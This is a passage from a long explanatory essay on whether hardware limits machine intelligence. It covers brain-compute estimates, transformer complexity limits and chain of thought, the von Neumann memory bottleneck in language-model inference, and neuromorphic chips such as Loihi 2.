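Oracle announced a cluster called Zettascale10 for 2026, with up to 800,000 Nvidia chips and a stated peak of 1.6 × 10²² operations a second. Such a high peak implies that the chips are working with numbers of fewer than 8 bits. At the B200's 8-bit speed, 800,000 chips would do 3.6 × 10²¹ operations a second, still more than Dettmers's estimate. Programs rarely reach a machine's peak speed, but the cluster could run far below its peak and still exceed any estimate up to 10¹⁷. Only an emulation in great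 biochemical detail would need more computing power than the cluster has.

Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, which would fill roughly 560 B200 chips at about 180 gigabytes each. Byrnes thinks this is far too high, because people don't learn nearly that much. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would take only 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he later raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes, which would still fit on one chip.

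### Running a system and training it

All these figures are for running a system that is already trained. Training takes far more computation because the system has to run many times while it learns. ResNet-152, another image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

By this measure, training takes much less computation for people than for AI. Byrnes points out that raising a baby to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the corresponding ratio may be several hundred million, according to an estimate he cites from Holden Karnofsky.

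A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 30 times as much, to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. If 10¹⁵ is about right, AI companies already use more computation to train a model than a person uses growing up. This comparison leaves out evolution's contribution, as does the comparison of how much data each needs.

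### When did the hardware arrive?

In the 1980s, Moravec first forecast that a $10,000 computer would do 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the necessary power to 10¹⁴, and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He was right. By 2020, Nvidia's V100 chip did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost just under $9,000. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, came out in 2022 at about $1,600 and does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

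Kurzweil's record is mixed. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his main estimate of the brain's computing power, early in the next decade. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But in 1999 he had predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019, and none does now. The RTX 4090 graphics card falls short by a factor of about 240.

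In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that by 2050 robots with computers of 10¹⁴ instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence. He believed that the growth of computing power determined how fast machine intelligence would advance, but he did not expect machines to match people as soon as the hardware was cheap. Kurzweil also knew that hardware was not enough, and devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software.

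### Why fast hardware was not enough

The K computer was ten times as fast as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, yet nobody in 2011 could have programmed it to hold a sensible conversation. This was mostly because people didn't yet know how. The transformer, for example, wasn't introduced until 2017.

The computing power needed for training also mattered, because researchers find out what works by training systems and seeing how they turn out. Even with the complete design of GPT-4 and all its training data, the K computer would have needed over 60 years at full speed to train it. A computer powerful enough to run a mind may therefore still be too slow to produce one in a practical amount of time.

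Better methods can make up for slower hardware. OpenAI found that, between 2012 and 2019, improvements in algorithms alone cut the computation needed to train an image-recognition network to a fixed standard by a factor of 44.

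## Does working one step at a time hold computers back?

A figure in FLOP/s doesn't show whether a machine does its operations one after another or at the same time. Brains do an enormous number at the same time. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard argued that they must, because neurons are slow. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. That leaves time for a chain of only about 100 neurons, each setting off the next. Nobody could write a program that recognised pictures in 100 ordinary computer instructions, so the brain must do many operations at each step.

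Feldman and Ballard were criticising theories of the mind. Researchers had modelled these theories almost entirely on serial computers, which carry out one instruction at a time. Their argument is strong evidence that the brain doesn't work like that. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the small number of steps the most obvious constraint on such theories, but not the only one. The number of neurons is another, because doing everything at once saves time but can require an impossible number of parts. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* points out that the brain can't have a separate unit for every line between two points on the retina. A million points have about 500 billion such lines, and the brain has only 86 billion neurons.

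The 100-step argument doesn't rule out a serial computer recognising a picture. Electronic components are about a million times as fast as neurons, and one processor can imitate many by doing their work in turn, but this can take a long time. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second, it does 5 × 10¹³ in half a second. A typical minicomputer of 1982, which carried out about a million instructions a second, would have needed about 19 months to do the same work. A processor that does a billion a second would need about 14 hours. Engineers can reduce this time by finding programs that need fewer operations or by building computers that do more of them at once.

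### Thousands of multiplications at once

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and multiply it by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second:

| Entry | Multiplications | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 1 × 5 = 5 and 2 × 7 = 14 | 19 |
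| Top right | 1 × 6 = 6 and 2 × 8 = 16 | 22 |
| Bottom left | 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 × 7 = 28 | 43 |
| Bottom right | 3 × 6 = 18 and 4 × 8 = 32 | 50 |

None of the eight multiplications needs the result of another, so eight multipliers can do them at the same time. Four adders can then do the four additions together, so the whole product takes two steps instead of 12. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, about a billion multiplications can run together, and adding each set of 1,024 products in pairs takes ten rounds. A machine with enough parts could therefore finish in 11 steps instead of about two billion.

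When a neural network multiplies two matrices, each row of the first can hold one unit's weights, and each column of the second can hold one set of inputs. A machine can therefore update all the units in a layer together, but it has to compute the layers in order.

Engineers originally designed graphics processors for video games, which apply the same arithmetic to millions of pixels. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its processors for other work. Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming cards and won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. More specialised chips followed. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which the company began using in 2015, has a grid of 65,536 multipliers.

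Graphics processors still run stored programs. They fetch instructions from memory in order, but each instruction applies to a whole group of numbers, and the chip works on many groups at once. Their main memory is also separate from their arithmetic units, so moving data between them still takes time and energy. They depart from the von Neumann design mainly by doing many things at once, and that was enough to overcome the limit implied by the 100-step argument. For recognising pictures, that limit lasted about thirty years after Feldman and Ballard's paper.

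In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) trace much of the recent progress in machine learning to this shift. They add that researchers changed their networks to suit the hardware. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, gave way to transformers, which process all the words they are given at once.

### A long chain of moves

Extra processors speed up a job only if parts of it can run at the same time. If a twentieth of the job has to run one step at a time, no number of processors can make the whole job more than 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

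Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. If you know only that the cups in places 2 and 5 were just swapped, you can't work out where the ball is now unless you also know where it was before. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order, which takes 1,000 steps.

A team of helpers working at the same time can finish sooner. Each helper takes two neighbouring swaps and writes a small table showing where the ball would end up from each of its five possible starting places. Other helpers then combine these tables in pairs, and so on, until a single table covers all 1,000 swaps after ten rounds. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added, and most experts believe that no method of reasonable size can keep it fixed.

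This shortcut works because the table has only five entries. Liu and colleagues give a harder example, Rule 110, which is like a one-dimensional version of the Game of Life. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's value in the next row depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. A helper who wanted to start halfway through would have to prepare an answer for every possible middle row, and a row of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

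Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, and predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If anyone found a fast parallel method for a P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

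A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers and then produces one word, or part of a word. A model with 100 layers uses all 100 whether the text has ten words or ten thousand, so a longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a set number, much as a McCulloch–Pitts neuron does. TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

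Their proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's values grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Earlier proofs that transformers can imitate any Turing machine assumed unlimited precision, which no real device has. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) later showed that the limit also holds at far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

If TC⁰ is as small as most experts think, a single pass can't reliably follow the five cups through an unlimited number of swaps, or always tell whether a long list of if–then rules leads to a contradiction. But Merrill and Sabharwal stress that these results apply only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. For the cups, those inputs could be very long. If combining two tables took three layers, a 100-layer network could in principle handle over eight billion swaps, though training might not find that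 method. Rule 110 is a more serious case, because no similar shortcut is known and the network could run out of layers much sooner.

Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, more speculatively, that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. Being easy to run in parallel lets companies train transformers on huge amounts of text, but it also restricts what one pass can compute.

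### Writing down the steps

The limit disappears if a transformer can write intermediate steps and read them back, much as people do on paper for long division. In the cup game, it could write the ball's new position after every swap. Each new word then depends only on the previous word and one swap, so the transformer can easily work it out in a single pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps. Their transformer can imitate a Turing machine at the rate of one written step for each step of the machine. It records what the machine writes and where it moves, and to find out what is on a square, it looks back to the last time it wrote there. What it can solve depends on how many steps it writes:

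| Written steps | What they add |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic (about 20 for an input of a million words) | Very little |
| Proportional to the input's length | Anything that a finite automaton can do, including the cup game |
| Polynomial in the input's length | Every problem in P, and nothing else |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Nearly all known results for a single pass still fall within TC⁰.

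The proofs that written steps help use a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In practice, though, written steps do help. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues gave transformers a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, adding "let's think step by step" to a question can be enough to improve the answer. They also cite a finding that worked examples help even if some of their reasoning is wrong, so part of the benefit may come from having more steps, whatever they contain.

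Researchers found a way around the limit four years after the transformer appeared, and a year before Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the limit exists. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The limit still applies to each pass, but it no longer restricts what a language model can do, because a model can make as many passes as its users will pay for.

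Writing out steps can take a long time. For a text of 10,000 words, a method whose steps grow with the square of the length would need 100 million passes through the model. At one word per pass and 50 words a second, that would take 23 days. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Written steps therefore replace a limit in principle with a practical limit on time and computing power. Some newer designs run the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results in which these designs can do more than written steps with the same number of repetitions.

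### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that AI developers have paid too little attention to the number of steps that run in order. Their serial scaling hypothesis is that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. They expect this to apply to predicting physical systems, planning a series of actions and answering mathematical questions.

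They call a problem inherently serial if no threshold circuit of polynomial size can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is not inherently serial, because the tables provide a shortcut. Rule 110 probably is, and so is predicting the motion of many colliding particles, since a suitable arrangement of billiard balls can act as a computer.

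They support the hypothesis with several experiments by other researchers:

- On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by writing many short ones and taking a majority vote, with the same total number of words.
- In a simulation of a humanoid robot, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units.
- Programs that play the board game Hex improved when they searched more positions before each move.

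The mathematics result is useful because it roughly separates the number of steps done in order from the total amount of computation. But voting is a crude way to use parallel computing, since each attempt runs independently of the others. The robot result is striking because the deeper network had only about a hundredth as many connections, though it may simply have been easier to train. The Hex result is weaker evidence about the effect of order, since a longer search also does more computation in total and can partly run in parallel.

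Some processes stay within the limit even though they take many steps. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and gradually remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that if each step uses a network limited to TC⁰, the whole process is also limited to TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. Their theorem assumes that the network has learned its task well and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the problem.

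The theory covers the hardest cases of a problem at unlimited sizes, whereas people mostly need good answers to cases of moderate size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many practical cases may have parallel shortcuts and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also compare school mathematics to a P-complete problem, but this is a weak example because most school problems take fewer than ten steps, which a network with 100 layers might manage in one pass.

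### Which results could still turn out to be wrong?

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a single pass stays within TC⁰ does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Neither does their proof that polynomially many written steps are enough for exactly the problems in P. The claims about what transformers can't do are less secure:

| Claim | Unproved assumption |
| --- | --- |
| One pass can't follow five cups through any number of swaps | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length |
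| One pass can't check every list of if–then rules for contradictions | TC⁰ is smaller than P |
| Some problems in P are inherently serial | Parallel methods can't solve everything in P |

Most complexity theorists believe all three assumptions. But in October 2026 OpenAI refuted another widely used assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. According to the hypothesis, each additional variable multiplies the time needed for the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor above 1. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm eventually grows more slowly than any such factor allows. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

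The refutation doesn't affect the claims about transformers, because it concerns the total time needed for 3-SAT, not how much of the work can run in parallel, and the new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation offers nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods people already use for such problems in practice.

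Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the mathematical results OpenAI released earlier that month brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. None of the computer science results in Fortnow's list, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), answers any of the three questions in the table.

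OpenAI's new way of multiplying matrices is relevant to one detail of Merrill and Sabharwal's work. They showed that if the number of written steps is only proportional to the text's length, n, a transformer can't analyse every grammar with unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, unless a Turing machine can do so in roughly n² steps. The best known method for analysing these grammars depends on matrix multiplication. OpenAI's result reduces that method's time from about n to the power 2.37 to about n to the power 2.25, which is still more than n².

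### Brains also need time for each step

If some problems are inherently serial, there is a limit in principle to how much parallel hardware can speed them up, and that limit will probably never go away. But it applies to brains too, and neurons are very slow. At 100 steps in half a second, a brain can perform about 720,000 sequential steps in an hour. A processor that runs a billion instructions a second, one after another, can run that many in less than a millisecond.

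Having to work through a problem in order gives people no advantage over computers, because a processor takes each step much faster than a brain does. Even a language model, which has to finish one word before it starts the next, can take more steps in order than a brain in the same time. A model with 100 layers that writes 50 words a second runs through 5,000 layers every second, while a brain has time for about 200 steps. Each step in the brain involves billions of neurons, though, so a processor's speed doesn't mean that it does an hour's thinking in a millisecond.

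## What does moving data between memory and processor cost?

A chip that runs a large language model can usually do the arithmetic for the next word far faster than it can fetch the model's weights from memory. This delay in moving data, called the von Neumann bottleneck, often limits how fast AI systems write. It may also limit how intelligent they can be, depending on how long the delay is and how far engineers can avoid it.

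### How the bottleneck got its name

In June 1945, von Neumann described the shared memory in a draft report on a planned computer, the EDVAC. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 30th*, historians generally consider the report the first documented discussion of the advantages of keeping instructions and data in one large memory. One advantage was that people could change the program by loading new numbers instead of rewiring the machine.

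John Backus, who had led the creation of the programming language Fortran at IBM, named the bottleneck in a 1977 lecture, published in 1978. Wordyard (2007) quotes him describing a "connecting tube" that carries one word, a small fixed amount of data, between processor and memory at a time. His main complaint was about programming. Backus (1982) argued in *Function-level computing* that ordinary languages copy the machine and make programmers think about one word at a time. To total a bill, for example, a conventional program goes through the items one by one, multiplying each price by its quantity and adding the result to a running total. In Backus's language, the programmer tells the machine only to pair prices with quantities, multiply every pair and add up the results. A parallel machine could then do all the multiplications at once.

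John McCarthy replied in *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978) that parallelism solves the bottleneck, and that programmers can express it in ordinary languages too. He was right about the languages, since people now program graphics processors in extensions of ordinary ones. But a thousand arithmetic units need a thousand times as much data as one, so parallel chips can increase traffic with memory.

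### The memory wall

Computers have long reduced this traffic with caches, small fast memories near the processor that keep copies of recently used data. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, warned that caches would not be enough. If a fraction p of requests find their data in the cache, the average request takes

t = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m,

where t_c is the time to read the cache and t_m the time to read main memory. They assumed that 99 per cent of requests succeed, that main memory was four times as slow as the cache, and that processors and caches were getting 80 per cent faster each year while main memory gained only 7 per cent. The average request would then take 1.5 processor cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once a request takes more than five cycles, a faster processor no longer finishes the program sooner.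 They called this the memory wall and expected computers to reach it within ten years, though they added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts that computers would stop improving.

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl objects to the fixed 99 per cent. The number of unavoidable trips to main memory depends on how much data a program uses, not on how many instructions it runs. A program that works for a long time on a small document rarely has to wait for memory. Ertl agrees that memory speed limits some programs, particularly those that go through a lot of data and reuse little of it. A language model writing for one person is an extreme case, because it needs nearly all its weights for every word and uses each only once per word.

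Memory has fallen behind processors. *Where Does the Performance Go?* shows processors improving by 60 per cent a year between 1980 and 2000, and the response time of main memory by 9 per cent. Over twenty years, those rates widen the gap between the two by a factor of about 2,000. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory became only 17 times as fast at delivering data.

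### What one fetch costs

Moving data farther takes more energy because a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI chip, estimates that moving one bit one millimetre inside a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At that rate, moving a 16-bit number one centimetre takes 32 picojoules.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. One 16-bit operation in its matrix units uses 0.7 picojoules. The table shows the energy needed to fetch a 16-bit number for such an operation.

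| Where the number is | Delay in clock cycles | Energy in picojoules | Operations for the same energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory beside the arithmetic units | 29 | 25 | 36 |
| Cache shared by the whole chip | 203 | 75 | 108 |
| Main memory | 566 | 210 | 300 |

For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit value takes as much energy as about 360 operations.

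Main memory and its link to the processor use only about a third of the A100's 210 picojoules. The chip uses the rest to move the number through its own circuits, so even if main memory and the link used no energy, a fetch would still take nearly 200 times as much energy as an operation. The energy used within the chip may also be the hardest to reduce. Cadence, a company that makes chip-design software, reports that as transistors shrank from the 45-nanometre to the 7-nanometre generation, the energy needed to read main memory fell by a factor of 6.3, while the energy needed to read memory on the processor chip fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4.

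### A model with 70 billion weights

Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on an H100. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that this chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second from main memory. It also lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, which requires half the weights to be zero so that the chip can skip them. With 8-bit numbers, the size in this example, the chip reaches the same speed without skipping any weights.

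To produce one word-piece (a word or part of one), the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights, which takes 20.9 milliseconds. It does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. These 140 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds. When the chip serves only one person, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for two later chips. The H200 has the same kind of processor as the H100 but faster memory. Each second, the B200 reads about 8 terabytes from memory and does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations.

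| Chip | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 20.9 ms | 0.071 ms | 295 |
| H200 | 14.6 ms | 0.084 ms | 174 |
| B200 | 8.75 ms | 0.031 ms | 281 |

The B200 generates text more than twice as fast as the H100, but the gap between its memory speed and its arithmetic speed is proportionally almost as large, because Nvidia improved both by similar factors.

### Serving many people at once

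Serving many users together, which engineers call batching, removes much of the chip's idle time. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's text. With 295 users, the H100's arithmetic takes as long as its memory reads. Each user still gets about 48 word-pieces a second, but the chip's total output rises from 48 to about 14,000. Beyond 295 users, each additional user slows down the others.

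Memory usually runs out first. A model keeps a record of each user's text so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast various chips could run several large models. Their results imply that Llama-70B, which is the size of the model in the example, needs over 0.6 gigabytes to store the record of a text of 4,000 word-pieces. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for only about 15 such records after storing the weights.

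More memory would not completely solve this, because the chip also has to read each user's record for every new word-piece, and users can't share these records the way they share the weights. The records for 300 users would total nearly 200 gigabytes and take almost three times as long to read as the weights. Davies and colleagues found that Llama-405B, a larger model, does only about 42 operations per byte read when it serves 32 users. The chip they modelled, which is roughly half a B200, would need about 560 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

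### Bringing memory closer

Caches don't help much with the weights. The B200's main cache holds about 130 megabytes, and the weights take up 70 gigabytes, more than 500 times as much. By the time the chip needs a weight again, it has overwritten the cached copy.

Caches work much better when a chip multiplies two large matrices, because the chip needs each number many times in quick succession. Google's Tensor Processing Units go further by passing numbers directly from one multiplier to the next. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that these chips use each fetched number more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead of an operation more than tenfold. This reuse requires many inputs at once, so most of it is lost when a model writes one word at a time for a single user.

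Engineers have also made main memory faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack could deliver 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after the B200, has eight stacks. At the 2026 speed, they would read the example's weights in about 4.3 milliseconds.

Only a limited number of memory stacks fit around the edge of a processor, and taller stacks are harder to make. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of stacked memory rose by 35 per cent per gigabyte, while an older kind of ordinary memory got cheaper. Ma and Patterson expect the capacity of a single memory chip to take more than ten years to grow fourfold from its 2014 level. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

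Keeping all the weights in fast memory on the processor chip would avoid the need for main memory. Cerebras and Groq tried this, but language models outgrew the space and both companies had to add external memory. One hypothetical chip in Davies and colleagues' study reads its on-chip memory at 117 terabytes a second but holds only 512 megabytes, so the 70-billion-weight model would need more than 130 such chips. Other designs, including some brain-inspired chips, do the arithmetic inside the memory.

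### Fetching less

A chip can also save time by reading fewer bytes. With 16-bit weights, the example model would take up 140 gigabytes and need 42 milliseconds per word-piece, if it fitted into the H100's memory. With 4-bit weights, it needs about 10 milliseconds. But rounding the weights too coarsely makes a model's answers worse, so developers can't keep halving the number of bits. Even with one bit per weight, reading would take 2.6 milliseconds, still far longer than the arithmetic.

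Another method is to use only some of the weights at a time. In a mixture of experts, parts of each layer consist of many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each word-piece. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one word-piece. At one byte per weight and the H100's memory speed, reading those takes 11 milliseconds, compared with 200 for all the weights. Storing all 671 billion still takes at least nine H100s.

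This method partly conflicts with batching, because different users need different experts. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 chooses 8 of 256 experts for each word-piece. If 32 users' choices were random, together they would need about 64 per cent of the experts in a layer, and each of those experts would serve fewer than two users on average. The chip would therefore read most of the model for each batch but use each weight only slightly more often than it would for a single user. To use every expert as often as an ordinary model uses its weights, a company would have to serve 32 times as many users at once.

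Companies can also split a model across many chips, each of which reads its own share of the weights. According to Davies and colleagues, eight of the chips they modelled could run Llama-405B at 86 word-pieces a second for one user, and 128 chips could reach 776. Sixteen times as many chips give only nine times the speed, partly because the chips must repeatedly stop to combine their results. Davies and colleagues conclude that when a model of this size works on a long text, no system using the memory available in 2025 could give a user 1,000 word-pieces a second. They estimate that newer kinds of memory could raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

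### Where memory is the limit today

Moving data from memory matters more when a model writes than when it reads. When it reads a user's question, it processes all the words together, so it can use each weight it fetches for the whole text. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when it writes as when it reads. Training is like reading in this respect, since the model already has the complete text.

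Memory speed hardly limits the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training. At its peak speed, a B200 needs about 0.24 milliseconds to multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers, but it can read both from memory in under 0.02 milliseconds. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured such a multiplication and found that moving data took 17.9 per cent of the energy, with reads from main memory taking only 3.8 per cent. Good software keeps the arithmetic units busy about 95 per cent of the time on this kind of work.

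Power limited the speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. At 1,000 watts the chip has to slow its clock, so any energy it saves on moving data lets it calculate faster. Rearranging the multiplication to move less data made the multiplication about 5 per cent faster than the best version in Nvidia's own software.

Training can still run short of memory. A chip has to keep many intermediate results until it adjusts the weights, and if they don't fit, it discards some and recalculates them later. Karfakis and colleagues used a computer model to predict how much energy better hardware would save. On average, the model's predictions were within 7 per cent of measurements on A100s. They predicted that doubling the size of the memory would save the most energy, 28 per cent, when training a 70-billion-weight model on 64 chips, partly because the chips would no longer have to repeat calculations.

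When DeepSeek-V3 wrote text on 144 chips, doubling the memory speed saved 26 per cent of the energy, but doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31 per cent. Karfakis and colleagues required the system to give each user at least 15 word-pieces a second. Faster arithmetic let it serve more users at once while still meeting that minimum, so each reading of the weights produced more text. When they kept the batch size and other settings fixed, none of the upgrades saved more than 6 per cent. A system that writes for many people may therefore not be purely memory-bound, even though the same model writing for one person is.

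### Ability or cost?

Singh and Kothari (2025), in *Augmenting Von Neumann's Architecture for an Intelligent Future*, make the much stronger claim that the bottleneck leaves the von Neumann design "fundamentally limited" in its capacity for reasoning, abstract inference and learning. They give no measurements to support this. They propose adding a Reasoning Unit, which would perform logical inference and planning directly in hardware. But programs on ordinary processors already do the tasks they want the unit to do, such as matching symbolic patterns and searching for plans. A special unit might do them faster, but that would not show that ordinary processors can't reason.

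The memory bottleneck affects how long a model takes to write text but not what it writes, because a weight has the same value however long it takes to arrive. If the H100's memory were a thousand times slower, the model in the example would write the same text, but at a rate of one word-piece every 21 seconds.

Such a limit can still make some uses impractical. In a long chain of reasoning, each word-piece has to wait for the one before it. To write a million word-pieces for a single user, the example model would need 5.8 hours on one H100 or about 2.4 hours on one B200. That may be acceptable for a mathematical proof, but a robot that has to catch a falling cup can't wait even a few seconds. Batching lets a chip write more chains at once but doesn't make any of them faster.

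Energy is less of a constraint. At its maximum power of 700 watts, the H100 would use about 4 kilowatt-hours to generate those million word-pieces, roughly what an electric oven uses in two hours. If it served ten users at once, each user's share would be close to a tenth of that.

Ma and Patterson expect arithmetic to keep improving faster than memory. If they are right, a larger share of each new chip's arithmetic units will be idle when the chip generates text for one person, unless engineers find further ways to fetch less data or use it more times per fetch.

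## Do chips built like brains do better?

Engineers can also cut the traffic between memory and processor by building a different kind of chip. A neuromorphic chip has memory beside many small processors, which often communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Other designs borrow only one feature of the brain, storing the weights where the chip uses them. If the von Neumann design limits machine intelligence, as Jung and colleagues suggest it may, such chips might do things that ordinary ones can't. So far their developers have mostly reported savings of time and energy, and the size of those savings depends heavily on how one measures them.

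### Neurons that send pulses

A neuron in a spiking network sends nothing until it fires, whereas a unit in most artificial networks sends out a number in every round, even if the number is zero. Each spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input, which leaks away over time. Suppose the total halves at every step, each incoming pulse adds 6, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 10. If a pulse arrives at every step, the total goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, so the neuron fires at the third step and starts again from zero. If a pulse arrives only at every second step, the total never reaches 8 and the neuron never fires. The chip does little work for neurons that receive no pulses, so a network in which few neurons fire at once needs little energy.

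Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, has about 120 small processors, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. The chip is digital and stores weights as whole numbers, and the pulses its neurons send can also carry numbers. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a machine called Hala Point. Intel says the machine can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Matching the human brain's 150 trillion synapses would take nearly 1,200 such machines and about 3 megawatts, while the brain uses 20 watts. Hala Point can, however, run its neurons 20 times as fast as a brain.

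SpiNNaker2, a chip from the University of Manchester and Dresden University of Technology, is less specialised. Programmers can use its 152 small general-purpose processors to simulate many kinds of neuron. In 2023 Khaleelulla Nazeer and colleagues ran a small language model on the chip. The model did about as well as an LSTM, a type of network that transformers have largely replaced.

### A microphone, a worm and a pole

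Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, used Loihi 2 to detect faults in a toy car from its sound. They trained a network to compress descriptions of normal sounds and then reconstruct them. The network reconstructs unfamiliar sounds badly, so a large error suggests a fault. With clean recordings, a faulty car got a higher anomaly score than a normal one 99.6 per cent of the time. In noise this fell to 80 per cent, and to 65 per cent when the normal recordings came from conditions that were rare in the training data.

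| Hardware | Time per sound | Energy above idle | Total energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi 2 (16-chip board) | 281 microseconds | 0.043 millijoules | 4.6 millijoules |
| Nvidia V100S graphics chip | 164 microseconds | 5.4 millijoules | 9.5 millijoules |
| Intel Xeon processor | 420 microseconds | 20.2 millijoules | 32.8 millijoules |

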